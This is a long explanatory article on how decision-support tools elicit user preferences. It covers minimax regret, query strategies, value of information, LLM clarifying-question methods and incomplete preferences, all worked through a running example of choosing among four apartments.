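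The table shows both calculations for the apartments. The averages treat all compatible weights as equally likely.

| Apartment | Maximum regret before any answer | Maximum regret after "C over A" | Average utility before any answer | Average utility after "C over A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 4.87 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5.67 | 6.17 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.87 |

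A is 6 points worse than B for someone who cares only about the commute, and B is 5 points worse than A for someone who cares only about rent. C is never more than 3 points worse than the best apartment, so a tool that uses minimax regret recommends C at the start.

After the user says they prefer C to A, the recommendation moves from C to B, even though the answer favoured C. The answer rules out people who care mostly about rent, who had the most to lose from B. B's maximum regret is now 2 points, for someone who cares only about quiet and would do best with C. C's maximum regret is still 3, for someone who cares only about the commute, because that person also prefers C to A and so isn't ruled out.

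The averages change in the same direction. B beats C for 36% of the possible weights at the start and for 55% of those that remain after the answer, but its average lead is only about 0.17 points. B beats C on average whenever the average commute weight is above 0.40, and here it is 0.43. A tool that had learned from earlier users that most people care more about quiet could easily keep recommending C.

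For some users, the new recommendation is worse. Someone with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 prefers C to A, and answering truthfully makes the tool switch from C, their best apartment, to B, which is worth 1 point less to them. Wang and Boutilier note in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that minimax regret can't rise as the tool learns more. Here the guaranteed maximum loss falls from 3 points to 2, but the user's actual loss can still go up. Asking the user to choose between B and C would fix the problem.

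### Is minimax regret too cautious?

Critics of minimax regret often say it is too cautious. In the example, the initial maximum regrets all come from hypothetical users who care about only one criterion, and few real users do. If the tool has good reason to exclude such users, it can, for example by requiring every weight to be at least 0.1. The initial maximum regrets of B and C then fall to 3.5 and 2, and after the user answers "C over A", they are 1.5 and 2, so the recommendations stay the same.

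A tool could also estimate how likely each set of weights is and maximise expected utility. Boutilier and colleagues agree that this is sometimes appropriate, but say that good probabilities are hard to obtain for something as complex as a utility function. They also think a good average is "cold comfort" to a user whose own recommendation turns out badly. Companies that used automated elicitation for procurement had complained about this, because they wanted a guarantee that a different choice wouldn't have saved them much more money. Maximum regret provides that guarantee, and it is also an upper limit on the expected loss under any probability distribution over the same possible weights.

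In simulations, minimax regret made much better recommendations than its guarantee implied. Wang and Boutilier tested a bidder choosing among 27 combinations of bids, with utilities from 0 to 1. The average guaranteed loss took up to 20 queries to fall below 0.1, but the actual loss was below 0.1 after five. A tool that waits for a tight guarantee may therefore ask many questions that barely improve its recommendation.

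Another objection is that minimax regret can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose someone else rents A before the apartment hunter has answered any questions. The maximum regrets of B and C are now 2 and 3, so the tool recommends B. If A comes back on the market, B's maximum regret rises to 5 and the tool recommends C. A's availability changes the choice between B and C, even though the tool never recommends A. This also helps explain the earlier surprise, because "C over A" rules out A just as renting it to someone else would. Still, A is not entirely irrelevant when it is available, because a user who cares mostly about rent would then lose a lot by getting B instead of A.

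The objection about scale is harder to answer, and it applies to expected utility too. Doubling all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences the same but can change the recommendation. After "C over A", the three types of apartment hunter from the previous section have probabilities of 0.10 for rent, 0.54 for commute and 0.36 for quiet. B's expected utility is 6.13 and C's is 6. If the tool doubles all the utilities for the quiet type, C's expected utility is 0.23 higher than B's.

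Boutilier (2003) warned that expected-utility decisions are sensitive to representation in this way. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that scale and probability are interchangeable. Doubling the quiet type's utilities has the same effect as raising its probability from 36% to 53%. They combine the two into a single number called loudness. They also argue that when an observer is unsure what someone else prefers, there may be no fact about whether the preferences under one hypothesis are stronger than those under another.

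Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose the tool rescales every utility function so that the user's best apartment of the four is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. After "C over A", the maximum regret is about 0.67 for B and 0.54 for C, so the recommendation stays with C. The original calculation used weights that add up to 1, which assumes that an extra point for commute is worth as much to someone who cares only about commute as an extra point for rent is to someone who cares only about rent.

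The best reply is to measure regret on a scale that means something to the user. If utility is the amount of money they would pay, a maximum regret of $200 has a clear meaning. Where money isn't suitable, the tool can anchor the scale with standard gambles between the same best and worst outcomes, though the choice of anchors is still partly a convention. Once one option is certain to be best, the choice of scale no longer matters, because that option's regret is zero on any scale.

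### When to stop asking

The strictest stopping rule is to keep asking questions until minimax regret is zero. The apartment hunter reaches zero in two answers, because after "C over A" either answer to "B or C?" settles the choice. In larger problems this may take far too long, and Boutilier and colleagues note that in some cases no finite number of the questions they use would reduce regret to zero.

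A tool can instead stop asking questions when regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, it could recommend B after one answer, but with a tolerance of 1 it would have to ask another question. In Boutilier and colleagues' simulated house purchases, the better strategies reduced minimax regret from 40% of the best achievable utility to under 5% in about 120 queries.

Chajewska and colleagues apply the tolerance to the expected loss, which lets the tool stop much sooner. After "C over A", B's expected loss is about 0.41 points if all the remaining weights are equally likely, compared with a maximum regret of 2. They tested this on utility functions that other researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. With the looser of two tolerances, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age assumed for the mother.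 The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst for any woman was 0.28. The stricter tolerance required 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average and reduced the worst loss to 0.087. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

The tool can also stop when no further question is worth the time and effort of answering it, which is the principle behind Boutilier's POMDP model. Asking "B or C?" would eliminate the expected loss of 0.41 points, so the tool should ask unless the user's time and effort are worth more than that.

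This rule can fail if the tool looks only one query ahead. In one version of Wang and Boutilier's method, the tool judged each query by whichever answer would help less, and stopped if that answer wouldn't reduce regret enough. It never asked more than five queries. When it stopped, its average worst-case loss was still 0.8 out of 1, and the actual loss was 0.3.

### What a regret bound guarantees

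If the tool stops after one answer and recommends B, it guarantees that none of the other three apartments is better for the user by more than 2 points. The guarantee covers only those apartments. Suppose the user also says they prefer B to C, which reduces B's maximum regret to zero. If an apartment with scores of 8, 8 and 2 then comes on the market, B's maximum regret rises to 1.5.

When new options are expected, a tool has a reason to keep asking about a user's preferences after it has identified the best current option. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to US heart-transplant policy, where the feasible policies change with the supply of donors and with clinical practice. Participants made about 40 comparisons each on average, between hypothetical outcomes rather than existing policies. The researchers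 wanted weights accurate enough to evaluate future policies as well as current ones.

A regret bound also assumes that the user's answers are accurate. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, a 2026 paper on choosing queries, formally assumes that the user has one true utility function and that no errors occur in giving or recording answers.

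One small mistake by the user can make the guarantee false. The earlier user mistakenly chooses C over A, although A is worth 6.4 points to them and C only 6.0. If they then correctly choose C over B, the tool identifies C as certainly best and reports a maximum regret of zero, even though C is worth 0.4 points less to them than A.

Zilberstein and colleagues allow for such mistakes by assuming that each answer could be wrong by up to a fixed margin. With a margin of half a point, "C over A" means only that A is at most half a point better than C. The true weights then stay in the set, and after both answers C's maximum regret is 0.5, which is at least as large as the actual loss. However, the tool can no longer prove that C is the best apartment, only that it is within half a point of the best.

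The other assumption is that the utility function has the right form. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if utility can be any function that never falls as outcomes improve, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They used a weighted sum instead and compared its predictions with those of language models given the participants' answers and written explanations. None of the language-model methods was more accurate. This supports using a weighted sum for transplant policy, but it is weaker evidence for apartments, where someone may refuse a commute above a certain length however low the rent is. For that person, even a maximum regret of zero would not guarantee a good recommendation if the tool had calculated it from weighted sums.

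## How does a tool decide what to ask next?

The apartment hunter has said they prefer C to A. The tool could now ask "B or C?", "A or D?" or "A or B?", and it needs a way to score these queries. One approach favours the query that most narrows the ranking, and another favours the query that most improves the recommendation. The first is older and more mathematically developed, but the second usually serves the user better.

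### Counting completions

A tool that stores only comparisons can score a question by counting how many full rankings each answer would leave possible. Before the first answer, eight full rankings are consistent with B above D and C above D. "B or C?" splits them four and four, "A or C?" five and three, and "A or D?" six and two. A tool that wants the full ranking should start with "B or C?", because either answer removes half the possibilities.

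No query with two answers can guarantee to remove more than half of the remaining completions. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024) explains that finding the full ranking from N completions therefore takes at least log₂ N queries in the worst case. For eight completions the minimum is three, and a tool that starts with "B or C?" achieves it. If the user says B, the order B, C, D is fixed and A can go in any of four places, which two more queries can find. The tool that started with "A or C?" and heard "C" has five completions left, so it may need three more queries, or four in total. The same formula gives the minimum of 215 queries for ranking 50 options from scratch.

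Counting completions is #P-complete, so no known method is fast for every partial order. Short lists are manageable because the program can work through sets of options instead of individual rankings. For each set that could fill the top places, it counts the ways to order its options, using the counts it already has for smaller sets. With 14 options there are at most 16,384 such sets, compared with up to 87 billion rankings.

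For longer lists, van der Hoog and Rutschmann's method works without counting. It finds groups of options that the tool can already rank and merges them into one ranking. It then inserts each leftover option by comparing it with the middle of the ranking, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It never needs more than a fixed multiple of the minimum number of queries.

### The 1/3–2/3 conjecture

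Sometimes no query splits the completions evenly. Suppose the only apartments are A, C and D, and the tool knows that C dominates D. Three rankings are possible (A, C, D; C, A, D; and C, D, A), and both available queries split them two to one.

The 1/3–2/3 conjecture states that any finite partial order with at least one unranked pair has a query for which each answer agrees with at least a third of the completions. S. S. Kislitsyn proposed it in the late 1960s, and Michael Fredman and Nathan Linial also proposed it independently. If the conjecture is true, a tool can always find a query that removes at least a third of the completions, so it never needs more than about 1.71 times the minimum number of queries.

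Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved a weaker version in 1984, with 3/11 (about 0.273) instead of 1/3. *Balancing Pairs and the Cross Product Conjecture* (Brightwell, Felsner and Trotter, 1995) raised this to (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.276. Nobody improved on that general bound for three decades. One reason is that the paper's proof also works for certain infinite partial orders, where the conjecture is false. One example is an endless list in which each option is known to rank above every later option except the next one. The best query for this list splits the completions at exactly (5 − √5)/10, so any proof of a better bound has to use the fact that real lists are finite.

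Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3-2/3 Conjecture*, found a way to do this. Their paper, dated 30 October, gives the first general improvement on the 1995 bound. They divide partial orders into three groups:

- If a large enough set of options is entirely unranked, some query has at least 0.367 of the completions on each side, which is better than the conjecture requires.
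- If there is no such set, but some option is unranked against very many others, an almost even split exists.
- If every option is unranked against only a few others, the partial order can look like the endless list. But when such a list is finite, there are better queries near its ends.

In the last group the improvement is tiny. For example, when each option is unranked against at most seven others, Aires and colleagues' formula guarantees a gain of about 2 × 10⁻²³. They call the overall gain microscopic and didn't calculate it. The full conjecture is still open.

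Other results from 2026 are more useful to someone building a tool. In *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, Gupta (2026) used a computer to check all 1.34 trillion partial orders on 14 options and found no exception to the conjecture. Only 128 of them have a best split of exactly one third, and the next-lowest best split is about 0.349. Gupta also confirmed, for up to 14 options, a stronger conjecture under which the tool needs at most 1.44 times the minimum number of queries. In *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, Aires (2026) proved that the best split approaches one half as the largest set of mutually unranked options grows. Near-even splits are therefore available at the start of a long interview, when the tool has ranked very little.

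The difference between 0.276 and one third matters much more to mathematicians than to users, because it only changes the guaranteed maximum length of the interview from 2.14 times the minimum to 1.71 times. A tool can avoid far more questions by not trying to find the full ranking.

### Why a narrower ranking may not help

After "C over A", five rankings remain:

1. B, C, A, D
2. B, C, D, A
3. C, A, B, D
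4. C, B, A, D
5. C, B, D, A

"B or C?" and "A or D?" both split the five possible rankings three to two, so a tool that only counts rankings has no reason to choose one over the other. But the answer to "B or C?" identifies the best apartment, while either B or C could still come first after any answer to "A or D?". Counting rankings makes "A or B?" look like the worst of the three questions because it splits them four to one, but if the user answers A, the tool can stop because C must be best.

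A tool that assumes utility is a weighted sum can learn more from asking "A or D?". No weights can produce the fifth ranking, so the answer "D over A" would leave only the second ranking, in which B is best. The question therefore has some value for such a tool, but less than "B or C?", which settles the choice whatever the answer.

Counting also treats every completion as equally likely. If a tool has information about its users, ruling out likely rankings is more useful than ruling out ones that hardly anyone has.

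### Strategies that reduce regret

Boutilier and colleagues designed several ways to choose queries for tools that use minimax regret. In their car-rental and house-buying problems, each feature or small group of features has its own unknown utility, and the tool keeps a lower and an upper bound on that utility. A query asks whether one of these utilities is above a certain number. An answer of "yes" raises the lower bound, and "no" lowers the upper bound.

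The halve-largest-gap strategy picks the utility with the widest gap between its bounds and asks the user whether that utility is above the midpoint. With *n* unknown utilities, *n* queries are enough to halve the widest gap. Boutilier and colleagues used this to prove that regret falls below any chosen level ε after *n* log₂(*m*/ε) queries, where *m* measures the total uncertainty at the start. But the guarantee improves slowly, and in the car-rental problem, which has 150 unknown utilities, halving the guaranteed limit on regret could take 150 queries.

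The current-solution strategy concentrates on the choice at hand:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is what the tool would recommend now.
2. Find the rival that could beat it by the most.
3. Among the utilities that make up the values of these two options, pick the one with the widest gap and ask whether it is above the midpoint.

If the answer raises the recommended option's guaranteed utility or lowers the rival's highest possible utility, the potential loss from choosing the recommended option over the rival shrinks. The opposite answer may not reduce regret at all, so the strategy lacks a guarantee as strong as halve-largest-gap's.

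The strategy is simpler with pairwise comparisons, because the tool asks the user to choose between its recommendation and the rival. At the start of the apartment search, it would recommend C, which could be 3 points worse than either A or B, so it might ask "A or C?" first. If the user chose C over A, it would then recommend B, which could be 2 points worse than C, so it could ask "B or C?" next and finish. Boutilier and colleagues expected the comparison version to work well but didn't test it.

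In their simulations, current-solution was one of the strategies that brought regret below 2% after 80 car-rental queries. Halve-largest-gap did poorly on the same problem because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. The researchers also tried a "myopically optimal" strategy on smaller problems. It calculates how each possible answer to every query would change regret, then picks the query with the largest average reduction. Current-solution reduced regret almost as fast with far less computation.

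Even so, the current-solution strategy took an average of 83 seconds to choose each car-rental query, which is too slow for a conversation. Limiting the calculation to five seconds barely changed the quality of the queries. Another strategy took a tenth of a second and worked nearly as well. It takes the option with the highest possible utility and the option with the highest guaranteed utility, and asks about whichever of their features is most uncertain.

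### Value of information

A tool with a probability distribution over utility functions can estimate what each query is worth. The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

VOI(q) = [sum over answers a of P(a) × (best expected utility after a)] − (best expected utility now).

Suppose all the weights that remain after "C over A" are equally likely. B is then the best choice, with an expected utility of 6.17. If the tool asks "B or C?", the user has a 55% chance of saying B, which raises B's expected utility to 7.04, and a 45% chance of saying C, which is worth 6. The expected utility of asking and then choosing is 0.55 × 7.04 + 0.45 × 6 = 6.57, so asking adds about 0.41 points.

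| Query | Rankings left by each answer | Chance of each answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 2 or 3 | B 55%, C 45% | 0.41 |
| A or B? | 1 or 4 | A 26%, B 74% | 0.33 |
| A or D? | 3 or 2 | A 80%, D 20% | 0.18 |

The question "A or B?" splits the rankings most unevenly, and it is worth nearly twice as much as "A or D?". If the user answers A, the tool switches its recommendation from B to C, which is then better than B by more than a point on average.

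These figures assume the user always answers correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the value of asking "B or C?" falls from 0.41 to 0.31.

Value of information differs from information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. Suppose the user has now said they prefer B to C. B is certainly best, so further queries about these four apartments have no value. But a tool that chose queries by information gain would keep asking, because the user's preference between A and D is still uncertain. There is a 36% chance that they prefer D, so the answer would carry 0.94 bits of information, almost as much as a fair coin toss.

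### Recommendations as queries

A tool can show the user good options and learn about their preferences with the same query. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied queries that show the user a set of options and ask for their favourite. They showed that, for a single query and under very general assumptions, the set with the highest value of information is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the user's own pick has the highest expected utility.

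The apartment example shows why. Suppose the tool asks "A or D?" and recommends C if the user says A, or B if they say D. This plan has an expected utility of 6.35. The tool could instead let the user choose directly between C and B. The user can't do worse this way, because they can always pick the apartment the original plan would have given them. Here, their expected utility rises to 6.57. The tool can improve or match any query this way, so it can limit its search for the best query to sets of good recommendations.

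This also makes the calculation easier. The value of a recommendation set is submodular, meaning an extra option adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. A tool can therefore get good results by starting with the best single option and repeatedly adding whichever option helps most. After "C over A", it would start with B and add C. Adding A or D would not improve the set, because this user likes C at least as much as either.

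The exact match depends on how users make mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier also gave worst-case guarantees for users who pick the wrong option at a constant rate and for users who err more often when options are close in utility.

### Planning several questions ahead

One-step value of information can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose C is worth 6 to the user, and a fifth apartment outside the city is worth 8 to someone who both drives and works from home but nothing to anyone else. Half of all users drive and half work from home, independently, so the new apartment's expected utility is 2. Learning that the user drives, or that they work from home, raises this to 4, still less than 6. Neither question can change the recommendation by itself, so a tool that looks one step ahead has no reason to ask either.

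But a tool that planned to ask both questions would find the one user in four who gains 2 points from the new apartment, an average gain of half a point. It would ask the second only if the answer to the first was yes, so it would ask 1.5 questions on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if the inconvenience of each question to the user is less than a third of a point.

Boutilier's POMDP model can find such plans. The user's utility function is the hidden state, and the tool holds a belief about it in the form of a probability distribution. At each step the tool can make a recommendation and stop, or ask a query and update its belief. The value of a belief *b* is the larger of two numbers:

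- the best expected utility from recommending something now
- the best value, over all queries q, of −cost(q) + [sum over answers a of P(a) × V(belief after a)]

The second number contains V again, so the tool has to work out what it would do after every answer to this query, then after every answer to the next, and so on. With 20 possible queries and two answers to each, three steps produce 64,000 sequences and six steps more than 4 billion. Boutilier and colleagues found that looking several steps ahead was feasible only for the smallest problems, so most practical tools look only one step ahead. As a result, they sometimes stop asking too early, as Wang and Boutilier's method did.

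### Asking or acting

An assistant built on a language model has to decide whether to ask anything at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method REVOIR, and it works entirely by prompting, with no extra training. For an ambiguous factual question, each turn goes roughly as follows:

1. The language model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation.
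2. It drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates how the user would answer if a given hypothesis were true, updates the scores, and works out how it would act next.
3. A scoring prompt estimates how good that action would be under each hypothesis. The average, minus the costs of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
4. The assistant compares this with the value of acting now, and asks only if asking is better.

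The penalty for asking a question depends on the length of the question and its expected answer. In one configuration, a question of up to 100 words and an answer of up to 50 carry no penalty. Above each limit the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it reaches 1, the score of the best possible result. An expected answer of 75 words would therefore carry a penalty of half the score of a perfect result, so the assistant would rarely ask for it.

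If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, acting also produces information, which changes the calculation. Suppose the assistant can show the apartment hunter B, which has a 55% chance of being right, and switch to C without any loss if they object. If objecting takes no more effort than answering a question, showing B is better than asking, because the user has to reply only when B is wrong. But if the action is signing a lease, the assistant should ask first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for both cases when they calculate the value of acting.

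The researchers tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the user could correct it. Standard assistants rarely asked questions, and GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when its reasoning effort was set above low. On household tasks, REVOIR, given no example users, satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

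These results depend on how accurately the language model represents the user's preferences. It writes the hypotheses, simulates the answers and scores the actions, so one error can affect all three. If the assistant wrongly treats it as certain that the user cares most about the commute, it will assign no value to asking "B or C?". The method held up in tests with an inaccurate model of the user, but the researchers have not yet tried it with real people. It also looks only one question ahead and, on the household tasks, asks all its questions before it starts to act.

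Some assistants offer help before anyone requests it, which gives them more options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as alternatives within a single POMDP. Waiting can be best, because the user may soon do something that makes the question unnecessary and because asking interrupts them. The survey also keeps the user's permissions in a separate record that changes only when the user explicitly gives or withdraws consent, so no level of confidence that the user would choose B authorises the assistant to sign the lease.

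### Types of query

A tool can often seek the same information in several ways. On the assumption that utility is a weighted sum, B is better than C exactly when the commute weight is above 0.4, or equivalently when B is worth more than 6. The tool could find this out with any of the following:

| Type of query | Example |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "Do you prefer B or C?" |
| Bound | "Does the commute account for more than 40% of what matters to you?" |
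| Standard gamble | "Would you rather have B for certain, or a 60% chance of an apartment that scores 10 on everything and a 40% chance of one that scores 0?" |
| Critique | The tool shows B and invites changes, and the user says "like this, but quieter" |

The pairwise choice is probably the easiest question to answer. Boutilier and colleagues note that people often struggle to put numbers on their preferences but are better at comparing outcomes. The bound question also requires the user to understand that 40% means 40% of the weight when each criterion is scored from 0 to 10. If the tool redefined the scores, the right answer would change.

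In the standard gamble, users make a choice instead of assigning abstract weights, but the choice involves risk. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a guaranteed B to the gamble even though they would choose C over B. A tool that did not account for this would wrongly rank B first. A single yes-or-no question about one set of odds gives only a bound on B's utility, but it is easier to answer than the series of questions needed for an exact figure.

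Pairwise choices get harder as the options become more complicated. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, cite evidence that people can't meaningfully compare outcomes with more than five or six attributes. They therefore recommend mostly "local" queries, which ask about a few attributes and hold the others fixed. PAPRIKA's two-criterion questions follow the same principle. A tool that treats groups of attributes separately must still ask some questions about complete options, because local answers don't show how much one group matters relative to another. Braziunas and Boutilier's method needs at most two complete options per group. They suggest asking the user to compare these options directly, which is usually much easier than comparing them with gambles.

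A critique lets the user raise what matters to them without waiting for the right question. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes making recommendations and collecting feedback on them as an alternative to direct questions. But feedback can be ambiguous. If the user says of B, "Like this, but quieter," they might mean that they would swap it for one of the quieter apartments on the list, A or C. Since they prefer C to A, the tool could then conclude that they prefer C to B. Or they might mean only that B would be better if it were quieter. The model already assumes that more quiet is better, so the tool would have learned nothing about what they would give up for it.

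Strategies such as current-solution also tend to ask about close contenders, and people answer least reliably when they are nearly indifferent. A wrong answer does little immediate harm, since either option would suit the user almost equally well. But a tool that treats the answer as certain may rule out the user's true weights, which could matter more when new apartments come on the market.

Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a user in this position may be tempted to say "I don't know", and that the tool can record this as a constraint that the two utilities are close. This works if the user is indifferent or nearly so. But if the user means that they can't compare the two options, the tool records a near-tie that doesn't exist.

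## What if the person has no settled preference to discover?

The apartment hunter has told the tool that they prefer C to A. When the tool then asks whether they prefer B or C, they answer, "I can't decide." They understand the question, but they don't know whether B's 3-point lead on commute matters more than C's 2-point leads on rent and quiet. Most of the methods described so far assume that the user has a preference and only needs the right question to reveal it, but the user may not have one.

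### Unknown, indifferent or incomparable

A user who says "I can't decide" between B and C could mean three things. They may have a preference they haven't worked out yet, they may be indifferent, or they may find the two incomparable, meaning that they neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. A tool that leaves B and C unranked will store all three cases in the same way.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell indifference from incomparability. Suppose B's landlord lowers the rent a little, which raises B's rent score from 4 to 5. Call this version B+. The user prefers B+ to B. If they were indifferent between B and C, they would also have to prefer B+ to C, by transitivity. So if they still can't choose between B+ and C, they were not indifferent between B and C.

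The improvement has to be large enough for the user to care about, so adding a single grain of sugar to a cup of coffee would prove nothing. The test also can't rule out a preference that the user hasn't worked out yet, because someone who is unsure whether they prefer B or C may be just as unsure about B+ and C.

| The user's state | "B or C?" | "B+ or C?" | Effect of more thought or information |
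|---|---|---|---|
| Has a preference but hasn't worked it out | "I can't decide" | Often "I can't decide" | May produce an answer |
| Indifferent | "They're equally good" | "B+" | None needed |
| Finds them incomparable | "I can't decide" | "I can't decide" | May change nothing |

The economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction that helps with the first and last rows. As Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) explain in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict between values. Visiting both apartments might resolve tentative incompleteness, but it would do little for someone who knows exactly how noisy B is and still can't weigh the noise against the commute.

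The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par as artists, since a slightly better Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. Yet anyone can compare Mozart with a terrible painter. Chang imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the terrible one up to Michelangelo, and argues that no single small step could make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a change that no single step seems to make, as with the grains of sugar. A user would give a decision-support tool the same answers whether Chang or the critics are right.

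### Several utility functions for one person

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of expected utility theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. Aumann wrote that completeness, the assumption that people can compare every pair, is inaccurate as a description of real life and "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Cettolin and Riedl, 2015, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*). He showed that a utility function can agree with all the preferences a person has, even if those preferences are incomplete. But because a single function ranks every pair, no one can recover the person's actual preferences from it.

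A set of functions solves this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if someone's preferences over gambles satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every u in U,

where EU is the expected utility calculated with u. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference between the two options. The set is also unique in a well-defined sense. (The proof requires some technical conditions on the possible outcomes.)

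This is the same calculation as the test for a necessary preference, but in Dubra and colleagues' theorem the whole set describes the user, so truthful answers can't narrow it down as they do in UTA-GMS.

Suppose the apartment hunter is torn between two sets of weights. One set (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) favours quiet, and the other (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) favours the commute.

| Apartment | Utility with quiet-favouring weights | Utility with commute-favouring weights |
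|---|---|---|
| B (rent score 4) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B+ (rent score 5) | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| B with a rent score of 6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The user can't rank B against C, and the small improvement doesn't change that. A larger cut in B's rent would, because B would then beat C on both sets of weights. Incomparability therefore comes in degrees, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. B and C each have a maximum regret of half a point, and no truthful answer will reduce it. A tool that keeps asking until minimax regret reaches zero will never stop with this user unless they make up an answer.

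People may also hesitate because they are unsure about the facts. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone choosing between insurance policies who doesn't know how likely they are to fall ill, or doesn't know how much risk they are willing to take. Economists model the first problem with a set of probabilities and the second with a set of utility functions. Better information can help only with the uncertainty about illness.

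### The money-pump argument

Economists often define rationality as having complete and transitive preferences. The best-known argument for requiring completeness is that a person with incomplete preferences could lose money through a series of trades.

Suppose the apartment hunter has reserved B and can exchange the reservation. Let B− be the same apartment at a slightly higher rent, with a rent score of 3. Its utilities are 5.2 and 6.2 under the two sets of weights, so the apartment hunter can't rank B− against C either.

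1. An agent offers to swap B for C. The user has no preference between them, so nothing stops them from accepting.
2. The agent then offers to swap C for B−. Again, nothing stops them.

The user could end up paying more for the apartment they started with. The loss is not certain, because this user is only willing to make each trade, whereas the stamp collector with circular preferences wanted to make every one. Defenders of completeness argue that rational preferences should not allow even the possibility of such a loss.

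The usual reply is that the user can avoid the loss by never ending up with something worse than an option they could have had earlier. After giving up B, they refuse B− and keep C. If their preferences are transitive and they can refuse any swap, this rule always leaves them at least one choice.

However, the rule makes choices depend on the past. Someone who started with C could accept B−, but someone who started with B must refuse it, even though both now hold C and have the same preferences. Critics find this hard to justify if only the future matters. Defenders answer that the person cares about the result of the whole series of trades, and that the rule protects that result without making them invent a preference between B and C.

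The rule blocks this money pump, so the argument shows that someone with incomplete preferences needs to remember what they have turned down, not that they need a full ranking. The same applies to a tool that trades on a user's behalf. If it considers each swap in isolation, it can make both trades without contradicting anything the user has said.

### What people do when they don't have to choose

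Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because someone who has to choose will pick something. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, proposed letting people postpone the choice. In the resulting experiment, participants came to the laboratory twice. They could commit to a sure payment or a simple lottery at the first session and earn a small bonus, or wait and choose between them at the second. Someone who was indifferent should have taken the bonus, so the experiment works much like the small-improvement test.

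An early report of the experiment, *Are preferences incomplete?*, counted only participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory. Two-thirds of them showed some incompleteness, and the average measure was about 17%. Danan and Ziegelmeyer also concluded in *Are preferences complete?* (2006) that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But people might pay to wait for other reasons, such as expecting to be in a different mood next week. Cettolin and Riedl point out that this interpretation assumes a link between incompleteness and a preference for flexibility.

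In their own experiment, they looked for a pattern that complete preferences could not easily explain. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 decisions. Participants could choose either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device chose for them.

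Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at most once, at the point where the known urn becomes better than the unknown one. Yet 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis chose the "indifferent" option at least twice. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only about 10% did so, which suggests carelessness was not the cause. The researchers had excluded 20 of the original 55 participants, mainly to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but the results were similar with everyone included.

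Some people may simply like leaving things to chance. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tested this with a further experiment on people who showed the pattern. About half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in ways that fitted both explanations.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed participants 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from a range of five. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other could say "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 or 50p if that menu determined their prize. About a third of the second group used this option at least once, and those who did used it on nearly half the menus.

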